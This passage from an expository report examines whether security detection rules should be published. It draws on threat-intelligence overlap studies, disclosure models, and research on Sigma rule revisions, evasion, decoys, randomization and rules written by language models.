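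*A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading sellers of threat intelligence, whose customers can pay hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. The study analyzed 420,173 indicators from 2013 to 2018 at an organization that subscribed to both. For 22 groups of attackers that both sellers claimed to track, an average of only 2.8% of the network addresses, 4.0% of the domain names and 2.5% of the file fingerprints appeared in both sellers' lists. The highest overlap for any group was 21%.

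The researchers also compared the two sellers with four free lists over a few months in 2018. Less than 1% of either seller's indicators appeared in any free list. Some of the free lists overlapped much more with each other. For example, 83% of the addresses in CINSscore also appeared in AlienVault. The researchers chose these lists because others often copied them, so that much overlap isn't typical of free lists in general.

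*Reading the Tea Leaves*, a larger study by Li, Dunn and colleagues, also found that most lists had low overlap, though a few overlapped significantly. It compared 47 lists of network addresses and eight lists of malicious files, from free and paid sources, between December 2017 and July 2018. The researchers repeated the analysis for a second period, two years apart from the first, and got consistent results.

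The overlap of list A with list B can be measured as |A ∩ B| / |A|, the share of A's entries that are also in B, so it depends on which list comes first. In the 2018 comparison by Bouwman and colleagues, two sellers' lists had 44 indicators in common. These made up 13% of one list but only 1.3% of the other, which was about ten times as long. An attacker who knew the longer list would therefore know a larger share of the shorter one than the other way round, although neither list would reveal much of the other.

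Organizations that share information freely may become more alike without learning much new. Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022), in *Helping hands*, studied a group of more than 4,000 volunteers who shared information about cyberattacks during the COVID-19 pandemic. The group mostly collected what the security industry had already published. Existing detection systems covered 58.4% of the domains on the group's blocklist when the group added them. The systems covered only 25.1% of the domains related to COVID-19, the group's original focus, so the volunteers did contribute something new there.

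### Why different lists can miss the same attacker

Low overlap seems to show that defenses are varied, but it may mostly show how little each list contains. Suppose two sellers search independently and each finds a share c of the domain names that an attacker uses. Both find c² of them, and at least one finds 2c − c². The overlap, as a share of everything they find, is then:

c² / (2c − c²) = c / (2 − c)

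If the two lists overlapped by 4%, each seller would list about 8% of the attacker's domains, and about 85% would appear on neither list. A domain that got past one seller's customers would also get past the other's about 92% of the time, even though the two lists shared few domains.

The sellers' searches probably aren't independent, so the true share could be quite different. If one seller watches European banks and the other watches American factories, their lists could overlap very little even if each covers its own area well. Nobody has a complete list of attackers' domains to check against. But the calculation shows that comparing what two defenses contain isn't enough, because variety protects an organization only if its defenses catch things that other organizations' defenses miss.

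Bouwman and colleagues found that when both sellers did list the same indicator, the slower one added it more than a month later on average, though this rests on only 44 indicators. In the meantime, the attacker could have kept using the same address or domain against the slower seller's customers. These results cast doubt on a CrowdStrike director's claim, quoted in the paper, that an attacker detected on one machine has to scrap all the equipment behind the attack.

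### What an attacker can assume about an unknown target

An attacker who knows nothing about a business can reasonably guess that it uses one of a few endpoint products, but can't safely guess its settings or whether it has its own detection rules. How much this uncertainty matters depends on whether the attacker needs to get into that particular business.

Suppose an attacker can evade a product that 20% of organizations use, but half of those organizations have a local rule or second defense that catches the attack anyway. A criminal who tries 10,000 organizations, and could otherwise get into all of them, gets into 1,000 (10,000 × 0.2 × 0.5). The local differences halve the number of victims, but the criminal may still be very satisfied. A spy who needs to get into one particular organization without knowing anything about its defenses has a 10% chance.

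The criminal can therefore prepare for only the most common setup. Preparing for a second product with the same market share would double the number of victims, but each further product would add fewer because the remaining sellers are smaller. The best targets are probably organizations that keep all the default settings.

If the spy finds out which product the target uses and can evade it too, the chance of success rises from 10% to 50%. The remaining uncertainty comes entirely from local defenses, which may be better than average at the organizations spies care about, especially if their rule writers concentrate on targeted attacks.

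Failure also has different consequences for the two attackers. If the spy sets off an alert, the target may start looking for an intruder and become harder to enter. The criminal can move on to the next organization, but in the example, 1,000 organizations that use the evaded product would catch the attack in some other way. Any of them could send a recording to the product's maker, which could write a new rule for all its customers. An attacker with a valuable evasion therefore has a reason to use it on only a few targets, even if it would work on thousands.

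## Whether detection rules should be published

Publishing a detection rule lets attackers search it for gaps and lets defenders use, check and fix it. Which side gains more depends largely on how easily attackers could have learned the rule anyway, and on whether anyone fixes the gaps.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and the missing key

In an 1883 paper on ciphers, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this rule, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, to "the enemy knows the system."

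A key is a secret value that a cipher's users choose. In one very weak cipher, for example, the method is to move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and the key is the number of places. If an enemy finds out that the key is 3, the users can switch to 11 and keep the method. Serious ciphers have keys so long that nobody can try every possible one.

People who object to secret detection rules often appeal to the same idea, usually with the slogan "no security through obscurity." But a plain detection rule has no key. The photo-gallery rule looks for the text "export-all," which has to match what the attack sends. Once attackers know that text, the company can't just pick a new value. It has to write a different rule, which is like replacing the whole cipher.

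Keys also limit the damage from a single theft. Swire (2001) pointed out in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* that an eavesdropper who steals one person's key still can't read anyone else's messages, even if everyone uses the same cipher. By contrast, an attacker who learns a shared detection rule at one organization knows the rule for every organization that uses it.

Kerckhoffs's principle still gives rule writers a good test, which is whether a rule would catch an attacker who had read it. A rule that checks whether the server's reply contains customer records comes closer to passing than one that looks for the page name "export-all," because a thief can more easily do without that page name than without the records. Many existing rules would probably fail, since Uetz and colleagues evaded many public Sigma rules in *You Cannot Escape Me*.

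### Swire's model of disclosure

Programmers say there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Peter Swire (2004), a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counselor for privacy, argued that each side is right under certain conditions, depending on how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Each kind of help can be low or high, which gives four combinations, and some detection rules fit each of them.

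| Swire's name | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | A detection rule that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | Low | High | A rule in a widely sold product against a well-known attack |
| Military | High | Low | A rule that one organization wrote for its own unusual network |
| Information sharing | High | High | A rule against a flaw that has no fix yet |
| Public domain | Low | Low | An old rule against an attack that nobody uses any more |

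Swire concluded that disclosure helps defenders most when many separate parties need the information, when there is no way to send it only to the friendly ones, and when nobody can order them all to install a defense. All three conditions apply to public detection rules. SigmaHQ can't list every organization that runs its rules, let alone make them update. None of the conditions applies to an army, which knows who its soldiers are and can give them orders.

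How much publishing a detection rule helps attackers depends on how often they can attack, how much they learn each time, and how easily they can tell each other. In the 2001 draft, Swire compared a secret defense to a pit covered with leaves. The first trespasser may fall in, but the next ones walk around it. Secrecy works well against a single attempt, but badly when attackers can make thousands of attempts with little effort and share what they learn.

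Swire made an exception for surveillance. An intruder who passes a hidden camera doesn't find out where it is, so even repeated visits reveal little. Swire therefore thought openness might suit firewalls and packaged software, but not intrusion detection.

This exception makes sense for a camera that the intruder can't examine. But an attacker who has a copy of a commercial security product can test attacks against it repeatedly and see which ones it detects, so its rules are closer to the pit than to the hidden camera. A rule that an organization wrote itself and never released is still like a hidden camera, because the attacker can test against it only on the organization's own network. Swire's exception therefore applies only to detection rules that attackers can't get a copy of.

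The model ranks disclosures as high or low and gives no numbers. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, argued that it is harder than Swire thought to estimate how much attackers learn from each attempt. A defender who underestimates this may assume that attackers need weeks when they need days. Shostack also suggested that attackers need only enough information about a defense to get by. Swire replied in a comment that, if so, there was less reason for secrecy.

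That conclusion follows only if attackers already have enough information. If an attacker is missing one necessary fact, even a short public description of a rule might supply it.

### Elastic's case for publishing everything

Elastic published its SIEM rules in 2020 and its endpoint protection rules later. According to Elastic's *Continued leadership in open and transparent security*, the second release contained every rule and signature the product was using to block threats, and Elastic would publish future changes in the same place. Elastic observed that SIEM vendors were increasingly sharing their rules, but most endpoint vendors were not.

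Elastic expected people to say that publishing its detection rules would make its product easier to bypass. It replied that attackers get the rules anyway, by extracting them from a computer that runs the product or by trial and error. This is broadly right, but it leaves out how long those methods take. The researchers who took RealSecure apart recovered the rules they needed for one attack but never got the full set. Elastic also flatly denied that a closed product makes motivated attackers struggle, which goes further than the evidence.

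The better argument in Elastic's *The secret is out* is about customers. It compares them to a security guard who knows where the cameras point, and therefore which areas need extra attention. Suppose the photo gallery has a second page that also exposes the customer list. A customer who can read the "export-all" rule will quickly see that it misses this page and can write another rule to cover it. A customer of a closed product would have to simulate the theft to find out, and might never think to do so.

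Elastic also relies on several layers of protection, so an attacker who gets past one rule still faces others. This helps less if the attacker can read all the layers and plan for them together. When Elastic published the endpoint rules, it said it intended to release material for more protection features later. Some of its protection was therefore still private, and its experience up to then doesn't show what happens when a company publishes everything.

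*The secret is out* also cites the growing number of data breaches as evidence that secrecy has failed. This is a poor argument, because breaches could have increased for many reasons, and public rule collections were growing over the same period. Comparing how often attackers evaded Elastic's rules before and after publication would be much more informative, but neither post does this.

Elastic has a commercial interest in openness. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* distinguishes a company's security reasons for disclosing information from its competitive ones, such as attracting business with an open standard. Elastic sells the software that runs the rules, and it told readers that rivals who copied its rules would still lack its architecture. A company that mainly sells rules would lose far more by giving them away. This difference probably helps explain why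 Elastic's arguments haven't convinced other companies, though it doesn't make the arguments wrong.

### What secrecy gains

A writer who helped popularize the slogan "no security through obscurity" later qualified it in a post for CERIAS, a security research center at Purdue University. The writer took some of the blame for spreading the slogan in talks from 1990 onward and in a textbook, and argued that obscurity does provide some security because it increases an opponent's work.

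Secrecy that only delays attackers can be enough if the detection rule is needed for just a short time. If a criminal group plans to use an attack for two weeks but would need three weeks to work out how a closed product detects it, secrecy protects that product's customers for the whole campaign.

Some empirical evidence supports secrecy, though it concerns software flaws rather than detection rules. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed in a more limited way. After full disclosure, the risk of a first attack was higher, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the possible targets.

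Attackers can use a description of a flaw to break in, whereas most detection rules only help them avoid notice if they already have a way in. Publishing an ordinary rule therefore probably has a smaller effect than the study found for flaws. But the result applies almost directly to rules that reveal an unfixed flaw, such as the filters that TippingPoint withdrew in 2007.

### Paid, delayed and private rules

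Most suppliers compromise between publishing everything and keeping everything secret. The best-known compromise is the 30-day delay before Snort's official rules become free to registered users. The delay does little to keep rules from attackers, who can subscribe. It mostly affects defenders who don't pay, because they wait 30 days for a rule that an attacker with a subscription can already read.

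The reason for the delay seems mainly commercial. Snort (2015) told users that the release date had essentially been the only difference between the paid and free versions, and that it wanted to add value to the paid one. It added a new category of "limited" rules, almost all of them against zero-days, which registered users would never receive. Subscribers would get them in a protected form that they couldn't read.

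The limited rules fit Swire's model much better than the delay does. They would help attackers most if published, because they may reveal a flaw that has no fix. Snort said it would keep releasing the vast majority of its rules after 30 days. But subscribers can't check the limited rules for gaps, so they have to trust that Cisco wrote them well.

According to Emerging Threats' *Frequently Asked Questions*, rules based on research by its owner, Proofpoint, go into the paid set, while rules from the community or based on community research go into the free set. A representative explained in the forum thread *ET Rules or Snort Subscriber rule* that the free set is updated daily, with no 30-day delay. If a user submits a rule that covers the same thing as a paid rule, Emerging Threats can move the paid rule into the free set. This also makes sense for security, because once an outsider has worked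 out how to detect something, attackers may have worked it out too, which makes keeping the rule secret less useful.

Proofpoint limits the paid set to commercial subscribers and qualified organizations doing a short evaluation, though individual researchers can also buy a one-year license for a single sensor. These limits exclude casual readers but can't exclude every attacker. Users of OPNsense, an open-source firewall, can get the paid rules free through its *ET Pro Telemetry edition* if they register and let their firewalls send information back to Proofpoint. Proofpoint then sees more of what attackers are doing, which may help it notice gaps sooner.

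A closed group tries to give information only to defenders. Microsoft's early-warning program, MAPP, works this way, and its members turn the warnings into rules for a much larger number of customers. Cisco Talos' *Microsoft Advisories* (2026) describes how Talos uses its membership to prepare Snort rules, and the paper's November list covers 16 Microsoft advisories. Customers get the protection without receiving Microsoft's notices, although they may learn something from the rules.

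Shostack compared such groups to a restricted market, where trading information costs more than in a public one. Larger groups also have more trouble keeping secrets. Suppose each member has a 1% chance of leaking something in a given year, independently of the others. A group of ten then has about a 10% chance of at least one leak that year, and a group of 100 has about a 63% chance. Swire made a similar argument about software fixes in 2001, saying that a secret that thousands of people need to know won't stay secret for long.

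The most private option is for an organization to write its own rules and show them to nobody. Fox-IT's own rules appeared in a disproportionate share of genuine incidents, which suggests how useful a few in-house rules can be. Outsiders can't buy a copy of private rules or read a description, but they also can't point out mistakes, and no other organization benefits. Many small businesses have nobody who could write such rules.

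An organization with the staff to maintain its own detection rules seems better off adding a few private rules to a large public collection than using either alone. The public rules cover a wide range of attacks and get outside review, and the private ones may catch an attacker who has prepared only for the public ones. The organization has to maintain only the private rules.

### How people revise and check Sigma rules

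The case for openness depends on readers finding and fixing mistakes in public rules. Sigma is a good place to check this because its whole history is public. In *Credible Threat Detection?*, Virkud, Wang and Bates (2026) found that contributors continually revise the rules, especially to reduce false alarms in response to user feedback. They saw evidence of informal evaluation, but also contributions from inexperienced people. They recommend more systematic and automated checks, and as a first step built a tool that helps reviewers spot duplicate rules.

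They also found that the versions of rules that had moved between Sigma and commercial SIEM suppliers had diverged. This makes defenses somewhat more varied, since an evasion of one version may not work against another. But a fix to either version may never reach the other.

Some of the community's changes to commercial rules could make evasion easier. Virkud and colleagues describe this observation as anecdotal, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. This could happen because each condition added to reduce false alarms gives attackers another way to avoid triggering the rule.

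Long and Evans (2026) found a similar pattern over longer histories in *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*. They studied 6,859 rules from Sigma and from a public collection run by Splunk, a company that sells a SIEM. In both collections, about 56% of the rules had their detection conditions changed at least once. That is more than twice the share Vermeer and colleagues found for network rules, though the two kinds of rule may need different amounts of revision.

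More than half of the revised rules both gained and lost conditions, so revision didn't steadily improve the rules in one direction. The researchers used a language model, with some human checking, to infer the purpose of each change, and concluded that roughly a quarter to a third of the rules went back and forth between catching more attacks and raising fewer false alarms. About 30% of the older rules changed more than two years after their first publication.

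Changes that reduce false alarms tend to stay in a rule. One such change is an exclusion, which makes the rule ignore certain activity. Suppose the gallery company's nightly backup also requests "export-all," and someone stops the false alarms by excluding any request that contains the word "backup." An attacker who reads the rule can then add "backup" to the request to avoid triggering it.

*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) tracked exclusions through nine years of Sigma's history. Contributors added them 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. About 87% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Exclusions lasted about as long on rules that were the only ones covering an attack method as on rules whose attack method was also covered by others, although there were only 71 in the first group.

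The researchers suggest that exclusions last because people usually review a rule when it raises an alert, and an exclusion prevents the alerts that would prompt a review. Among exclusions based on a file's name or location, they found that an ordinary program could satisfy 64% without special privileges, and 33% required permission to write to a protected folder.

Most of the exclusions may still be justified. The gallery company's backup, for example, may still run every night, in which case removing the exclusion would bring the false alarms back. The program also mislabeled some changes. When one of the researchers labeled a sample by hand, about 83% of the changes that the program had flagged as new exclusions really were new exclusions. Still, reviewers could start with the 12% of file exclusions that were both broad and open to any program.

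Organizations could also keep their exclusions private. Since 2024, Sigma has allowed users to store exclusions in separate files that apply to many rules at once. SigmaHQ could publish a rule with few exclusions, and each organization could privately add its own. An attacker would then have to guess what a particular organization ignores. But every organization would have to deal with false alarms that the community now removes for everyone.

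Outsiders do find problems in public rules when they look. Rajendran (2026), a detection engineer at Meta, presented an audit of more than 2,000 public rules for cloud services from SigmaHQ and Elastic. One in three had significant defects. Some searched for log fields that don't exist, including fields invented by the AI that generated the rule, and some missed 80% of realistic variations on an attack. Publication made the audit possible, which supports openness, but the defects had survived until then in collections that anyone could read, which counts against it. Closed rules may be better or worse, but outsiders can't easily check.

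### A race between evasion and repair

A simple calculation can combine the effect of publication on attackers with its effect on repairs. Suppose attackers take E days to find a way around a new rule, and defenders then take U days to notice and install a repair. The rule works for E days and fails for U days, and then the cycle starts again. Defenders are therefore exposed for this share of the time:

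U / (E + U)

The table uses invented numbers to illustrate the formula. They are based on the assumption that publishing a rule lets attackers evade it ten times sooner and defenders repair it ten times faster.

| | Days until evasion (E) | Days until repair (U) | Share of time exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open rule | 3 | 1 | 25% |
| Secret rule | 30 | 10 | 25% |
| Open rule, attackers ten times faster | 0.3 | 1 | 77% |
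| Secret rule, attackers ten times faster | 3 | 10 | 77% |

The open and secret rules do equally well because only the ratio of E to U matters. If attackers become ten times faster, exposure rises for both rules, despite the secrecy of one and the quick repairs of the other. Repairs would also have to become ten times faster to bring the exposure back to 25%.

Publishing a rule reduces exposure only if it speeds up repairs by a larger factor than it speeds up evasion. If a company publishes a rule and nobody else helps maintain it, attackers might need only three days to evade it while repairs still take ten, and exposure rises from 25% to 77%. The formula therefore supports publishing rules that many people will use and repair, and keeping private those that nobody else will maintain.

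Two detection rules can fail for the same total time each year and still lead to different amounts of harm. In the first two rows of the table, the open rule fails about 91 times a year for a day each time, and the secret rule fails about nine times for ten days each. A thief who needs an hour to copy the customer list would have far more chances against the open rule, but would need a new evasion for each one. A spy who wants to stay on the network for a week would do better against the secret rule.

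Nobody seems to have measured E and U for the same set of rules. Long and Evans found that, among rules that were revised, the median time to the first revision was 60 days in Sigma and 148 in Splunk's collection. But those periods start when the rule first appears in the collection, not when someone evades it, and many of the revisions were meant to reduce false alarms. In some cases, one change to a rule's structure undid the previous one. Half of these reversals came within about five days in Sigma and seven in Splunk's collection. Some corrected obvious errors, such as typing mistakes, which are much easier to notice than missed attacks.

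AI is likely to shorten both E and U. SPECTRA already finds evasions automatically, and other systems can now write detection rules. *From Texts to Rules* (2026) describes one that writes Sigma rules from attack reports, and SigmaHQ accepted four of its rules. In *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit*, Shoaib and colleagues used a program to generate rules from published attack code. These rules detected attacks on 43 of 45 software flaws, compared with 32 for Splunk's rules. Both systems write new rules, but they could probably help repair old ones too.

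But writing the repair may be only a small part of U. Suppose the ten days for the secret rule consist of eight days to notice the evasion, one to write the repair and one to install it. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, U falls only to 9.1 days. Against attackers who need three days, exposure drops from 77% to 75%. Defenders would gain much more from noticing evasions sooner, which is hard because a missed attack produces no alert.

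Publishing a repair can also help attackers. As with the PHP fixes, they can compare the old and new versions to find the gap, then use it against organizations that haven't updated. Those organizations remain exposed until they install the repair, and customers of a supplier whose version has diverged from the shared one may wait much longer for it.

The formula also assumes that defenders start a repair only after attackers succeed. But defenders could run the same automated search for evasions themselves, and a gap they closed before anyone used it would cause no exposure. The maker of a closed product can search its own rules this way, and when rules are public, customers, researchers and competitors can too.

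## Ways to make a shared defense less predictable

Knowing a public rule helps an attacker most when the attack can work without triggering it and the attacker can tell who runs it. Defenders can write rules that detect behavior the attack requires, in which case everyone can run the same rules with little danger. Otherwise, they can add secret differences, so that an attacker who has studied one organization's defenses still has to guess at another's.

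### Rules about behavior an attack can't avoid

*Summiting the Pyramid*, from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense at the American nonprofit MITRE, scores detection rules by how much effort an attacker needs to evade them. The name refers to the Pyramid of Pain, in which David Bianco ranked the traces attackers leave by how hard they are to change. The Center's *Overview* puts file fingerprints at the bottom, because an attacker can get a new one by changing one byte of a program.

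The method places each condition of a rule on a grid. The five rows range from values an attacker can change at will, through features of the tools involved, to behavior at the core of the technique. The three columns show where in the operating system the record comes from. Records made deeper in the system score higher, because attackers can sometimes avoid those made near the surface by dealing directly with a deeper part.

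The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *How to Score Resistance to Adversary Evasion Over Time* works through a public Sigma rule against Cobalt Strike, a tool for testing defenses that criminals also use. The rule looks for certain names of communication channels that appear in the tool's configuration profiles. The names aren't built into the tool, and some of them imitate ordinary Windows names. An attacker can easily change them, so they score 1. The rule also has an exclusion for ordinary Windows programs, which scores 3 because an attacker would find it harder to manipulate. When several conditions must all hold, the rule gets the lowest of their scores:

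min(1, 1, 3) = 1

This matches Mutz and colleagues' point that an attacker only has to break one condition. The rule stays in the bottom row even though its records come from deep in the system, which is the best column.

Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke (2024), in *Summiting the Pyramid*, give three steps for writing a better rule:

1. Find sets of traces that appear however an attacker carries out the technique.
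2. Choose the sets most specific to malicious behavior, putting resistance to evasion ahead of accuracy.
3. Exclude known harmless activity, using only details that an attacker would struggle to imitate.

In the photo-gallery example, these steps favor a rule about customer records leaving the server over one about the text "export-all."

Many public rules fall short at the third step, because Dhananjeyan and U found that ordinary programs can satisfy most of Sigma's exclusions based on a file's name or location. A rule that detects behavior attackers can't avoid is still easy to evade if they can pose as one of its exceptions.

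The main drawback is false alarms, because legitimate users often do the same things as attackers. For example, Windows lets programs schedule tasks to run later, and intruders use this to keep their software running. Suppose a company's computers create 2,000 legitimate tasks a month and an intruder creates one. A rule that flags every new task will catch the intruder's, but only one of its 2,001 alerts will be real. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0* tries to reduce false alarms by adding context, such as other techniques that tend to occur alongside the suspicious one. Cunningham (2026) asks organizations to try the approach on one or two techniques and report how it affects their false alarms, workload and missed attacks. These results will matter more than the scores, which mostly come from reasoning about what an attacker would have to change.

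A rule can also detect a technique despite small changes and still miss a different way of carrying it out. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) therefore adds a measure of breadth. If an organization's rules detect two of the eight known ways to carry out a technique, its coverage is 2/8. Many security teams color a technique green on a chart once any rule is labeled with it, so two organizations with the same green box may have very different protection. The center's new calculator automatically estimates the coverage, precision and evasion resistance of Sigma rules.

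The calculator can score rules in public collections, and Adams and colleagues note that Sigma's repository has a label for these scores. Attackers can therefore use the scores to find the weakest rules. Publishing the scores makes sense only if defenders fix those rules, and that work has started slowly. CrowdStrike, which took part in the project, reports that the team scored over 50 public Sigma rules and improved four. The collection now has more than 3,000 rules.

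### An example with ten checks

Some attacks have no trace that is both unavoidable and unusual. Defenders can then try to keep attackers from knowing which traces they check.

Suppose there are ten possible checks for an attack, and every version of the attack triggers exactly two of them. The attacker can choose which two. Each organization can run only three checks, because every check takes computing time and raises some false alarms.

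If everyone runs the same three of ten published checks, the attacker picks a version of the attack that trips only two of the other seven, and nobody catches it. If each organization instead secretly draws three of the ten at random, 56 of the 120 possible draws contain neither of the checks that the attack trips, so an organization misses it about 47% of the time. The chance that five organizations all miss it is (56/120)⁵, or about 2%.

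A third arrangement shows that secrecy and variety contribute differently to this result. In this arrangement, the five organizations jointly draw one set of three checks and keep it secret.

| | Chance that a given organization catches the attack | Chance that all five miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Same three checks, published | 0% | 100% |
| Same three checks, secret | 53% | 47% |
| Separate secret draws | 53% | 2% |

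Secrecy raises each organization's chance of catching the attack from 0% to 53%. Variety makes it very unlikely that every organization misses the attack, though it doesn't raise any single organization's chance. Variety also limits the damage from a leak. An attacker who learns one organization's three checks can evade them every time, but each of the others still has a 53% chance of catching that version.

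The 2% figure is useful only if an organization that catches the attack tells the others. Without sharing, an average of 2.3 of the five organizations miss it, and the chance that at least one does is about 96%. A criminal who wants any victim will nearly always find one. But suppose the attacker goes from one organization to the next, and the first to catch the attack warns the rest in time for them to block it. The average number of victims is then:

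q + q² + q³ + q⁴ + q⁵ ≈ 0.86, where q = 56/120

Sharing cuts the losses by more than half. If the attacker hits all five within a minute, warnings come too late and the average goes back to 2.3. Organizations also have to be careful about what they share. A recording of the attack helps the others without necessarily revealing which check caught it.

The example also assumes that all ten checks are equally good. Suppose instead that three of them cover behavior the attack can't avoid, so that every version of it trips at least two of the three, and that the other seven are useless. An organization that runs the three good checks always catches the attack, even if the attacker has read them. An organization that draws three of the ten at random catches a version that trips only two checks 53% of the time. Organizations should therefore all run the few checks that are hard to evade and randomize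 only among the rest.

Finally, in the example, the attacker gets only one attempt. A version of the attack could trip any of 45 pairs of checks, and any draw of three checks misses 21 of those pairs. An attacker who can try two different versions against the same organization has about a 72% chance that at least one goes unnoticed. The other attempt may trigger an alert, but that helps only if someone acts on it quickly.

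### Keys and hidden thresholds

A secret draw works somewhat like a cipher key. The ten checks can be public, while each organization keeps its own selection secret and can change it after a leak. The key is weak, however, because an attacker who knows nothing about the draw still evades the selected checks 47% of the time, whereas a wrong guess at a good cipher's key reveals nothing useful.

Changing the draw regularly helps most against intruders who stay. If an organization makes a new draw every week, a thief who leaves within a day faces only one draw, but a spy who repeats the same activity for four weeks faces four and has about a 95% chance of being detected by at least one of them.

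An organization can also hide the numerical limit in a rule instead of hiding which rules it uses. Suppose the company with the photo gallery raises an alert when one visitor downloads more than 500 customer records in an hour. A thief who knows this can take 499 an hour and copy a list of 12,000 records in about a day. If the company instead secretly picks its limit at random between 100 and 500, a thief who takes 300 an hour has about a 50% chance of exceeding it. To be sure of avoiding an alert, the thief has to stay at 100 an hour, and the same theft takes five days.

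The delay gives the company more time to notice other signs of the theft. But a company that draws a limit near 100 will get more false alarms from busy customers, and a thief who needs only 50 records isn't affected. The thief may also be able to find the unpublished limit by downloading faster and faster until the system reacts. That is easy if the system immediately blocks anyone who goes over the limit, and harder if it quietly alerts an analyst.

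Machine-learning detectors can have local differences without anyone choosing them. AMIDES, which trains on each organization's own logs, is an example.

Secret settings that differ between customers make systems harder to maintain. An analyst who moves to another client's network can't assume that the same activity will raise the same alert, and a supplier can't easily reproduce a fault without knowing the customer's settings. If the supplier randomly chooses every customer's settings and keeps a list, an intruder who steals the list learns them all. Each customer's software can avoid this by choosing the settings locally, but then the supplier can't tell which customers have a gap.

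### Decoys

A decoy is a file, account or server that exists only to reveal intruders who use it. The gallery company could add a fake customer to its customer list, with an email address the company controls. Nobody has a legitimate reason to write to that address, so any message suggests that someone has taken the list. The alert doesn't depend on how the thief got in or which rules they evaded, so decoys can detect attacks that nobody has written a rule for yet, as one of Amazon's did with the PHP flaws.

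Attackers who know that an organization uses decoys can still have trouble avoiding them. Suppose an intruder finds 20 promising files, five of which are decoys, and opens four at random. The chance of missing all the decoys is (15 × 14 × 13 × 12) / (20 × 19 × 18 × 17), or about 28%, so the intruder has about a 72% chance of setting off an alert. But an intruder who already knows which file to take can avoid all the decoys.

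Decoys have to be believable, and a busy team may not keep them up to date. A file meant to look like a current customer list is unconvincing if nobody has changed it for three years. Organizations that buy decoys from the same supplier may also end up with the same invented names and file layouts, so an attacker who learns to recognize them at one organization can recognize them at the others.

An attacker who recognizes a decoy can also set off false alarms with it on purpose, a tactic called over-stimulation. If the company automatically disconnects any computer that opens the decoy file, the attacker could trick employees into opening it and get their computers disconnected. The invented email address is safer because a false alarm there only takes up an analyst's time.

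### Random variation in the software

Artificial diversity works below the level of detection rules, by disrupting attacks that depend on a program's internal details. The workshop report by Birman and Schneider describes several kinds:

- Changing where a program keeps its data in memory, as Windows Vista did.
- Giving each copy its own code for basic instructions, so that instructions an attacker inserts in the standard code make no sense to it.
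- Storing values in a different form in each copy, so that an attacker can't easily replace one with a value of their choice.

According to one speaker cited in the report, an attack on a program protected this way typically stops after two to four instructions. The program has usually crashed by then, but the attacker hasn't taken control of it.

Suppose a security product is installed on 10,000 computers and has a flaw that lets an attacker take it over. The attacker must know the location of one piece of data, which each copy places at random in one of 256 locations. An attacker who picks one location and tries it once on every computer takes over the product on about 39 of them and crashes it on the rest.

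This is much better than 10,000 takeovers if the main concern is stolen data. It is less reassuring if the crashes leave the computers unprotected or unusable. According to the workshop report, staying available is crucial for the Air Force in combat, and there were no good solutions for the outages this defense can cause.

This protection depends on chance, so it weakens when the attacker can try again. If a crashed copy restarts with the data in the same place, an attacker who tries each of the 256 locations in turn is certain to succeed. If the data moves to a new random location at each restart, the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding within 256 attempts. Using more locations makes guessing slower, but a record saved after a crash may reveal the secret layout without any guessing.

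Randomization also makes legitimate work harder. Programmers have more trouble finding a fault when every copy is different, and programs can't share code in the usual way. The 2008 report says the methods of the time didn't handle interpreted languages, in which another program reads and carries out the instructions. It also found no good way to measure how much diversity a system has, so it's hard to judge whether the inconvenience is worthwhile.

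Randomizing each copy of a shared security product helps defend against attacks on the product itself. This matters because an attacker who took over a common endpoint program could do far more than evade one rule. But randomization doesn't stop attackers from evading shared rules, because every copy still applies the same ones.

### Rules written by language models

The most direct way for a team to get unusual detection rules is to write its own, but small teams rarely have time. In 2025 and 2026, researchers built several systems in which language models do most of the writing.

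*RULEAUTOPILOT* (Rehman, Piplai and Kantarcioglu, 2026) describes a system that starts from a recording of the network traffic a malicious program produces. The system first removes traffic that harmless programs also produce, which eliminates 88.8% of the background connections and 2.0% of the relevant ones. A language model then writes Suricata rules from the remaining traffic. The system tests whether Suricata accepts each rule, whether the rule matches the malicious recording, and whether it avoids raising alerts on harmless traffic. If a rule fails, the system tries up to three times to repair it.

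The researchers tested the system on 1,296 recordings from 192 families of malicious software. They compared its alerts with those of Emerging Threats' open rules and calculated F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Testing and repair raised the average score from 0.443 to 0.539. The final test, on harmless recordings, cut the share that set off an alert from 0.128% to 0.006%. However, 306 of the malicious recordings scored zero, either because the system produced no valid rule or because its rules missed all the relevant traffic. The system also did worse on encrypted traffic, averaging 0.355 on mostly encrypted recordings and 0.614 on mostly unencrypted ones.

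*GRIDAI* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that concentrates on repairing rules. When a new attack arrives, a language model decides whether it is a variation on one that an existing rule covers. If so, the system rewrites that rule and accepts the change only if the new version catches both the new attack and a saved example of the old one.

GRIDAI produced 27 rules from 75 training examples. The rules caught 206 of 216 real-world web attacks (95.4%) and raised no false alarms on more than 18,000 harmless samples. When the researchers turned off repair, the system wrote 73 rules, caught slightly fewer attacks and raised false alarms on 1.4% of the harmless samples. When they turned off testing during rule writing, it caught only 72.2% of the attacks, and 14% of its rules didn't load. The choice of language model mattered less than testing, since the full system caught between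 86.6% and 95.4% of the attacks with five models.

AutoSigma, described in *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (Ghaffarzadegan, Nour and colleagues, 2026), turns a written report about an attack into detection rules. It splits the attack into steps, finds the most similar rules in SigmaHQ's collection, and uses a language model to adapt them. Another model reviews the drafts for up to five rounds. On five reports about one hacking group, AutoSigma with OpenAI's model produced an average of 25 rules per report and covered 91.2% of the techniques described. ChatGPT alone produced six rules and covered 20.2%.

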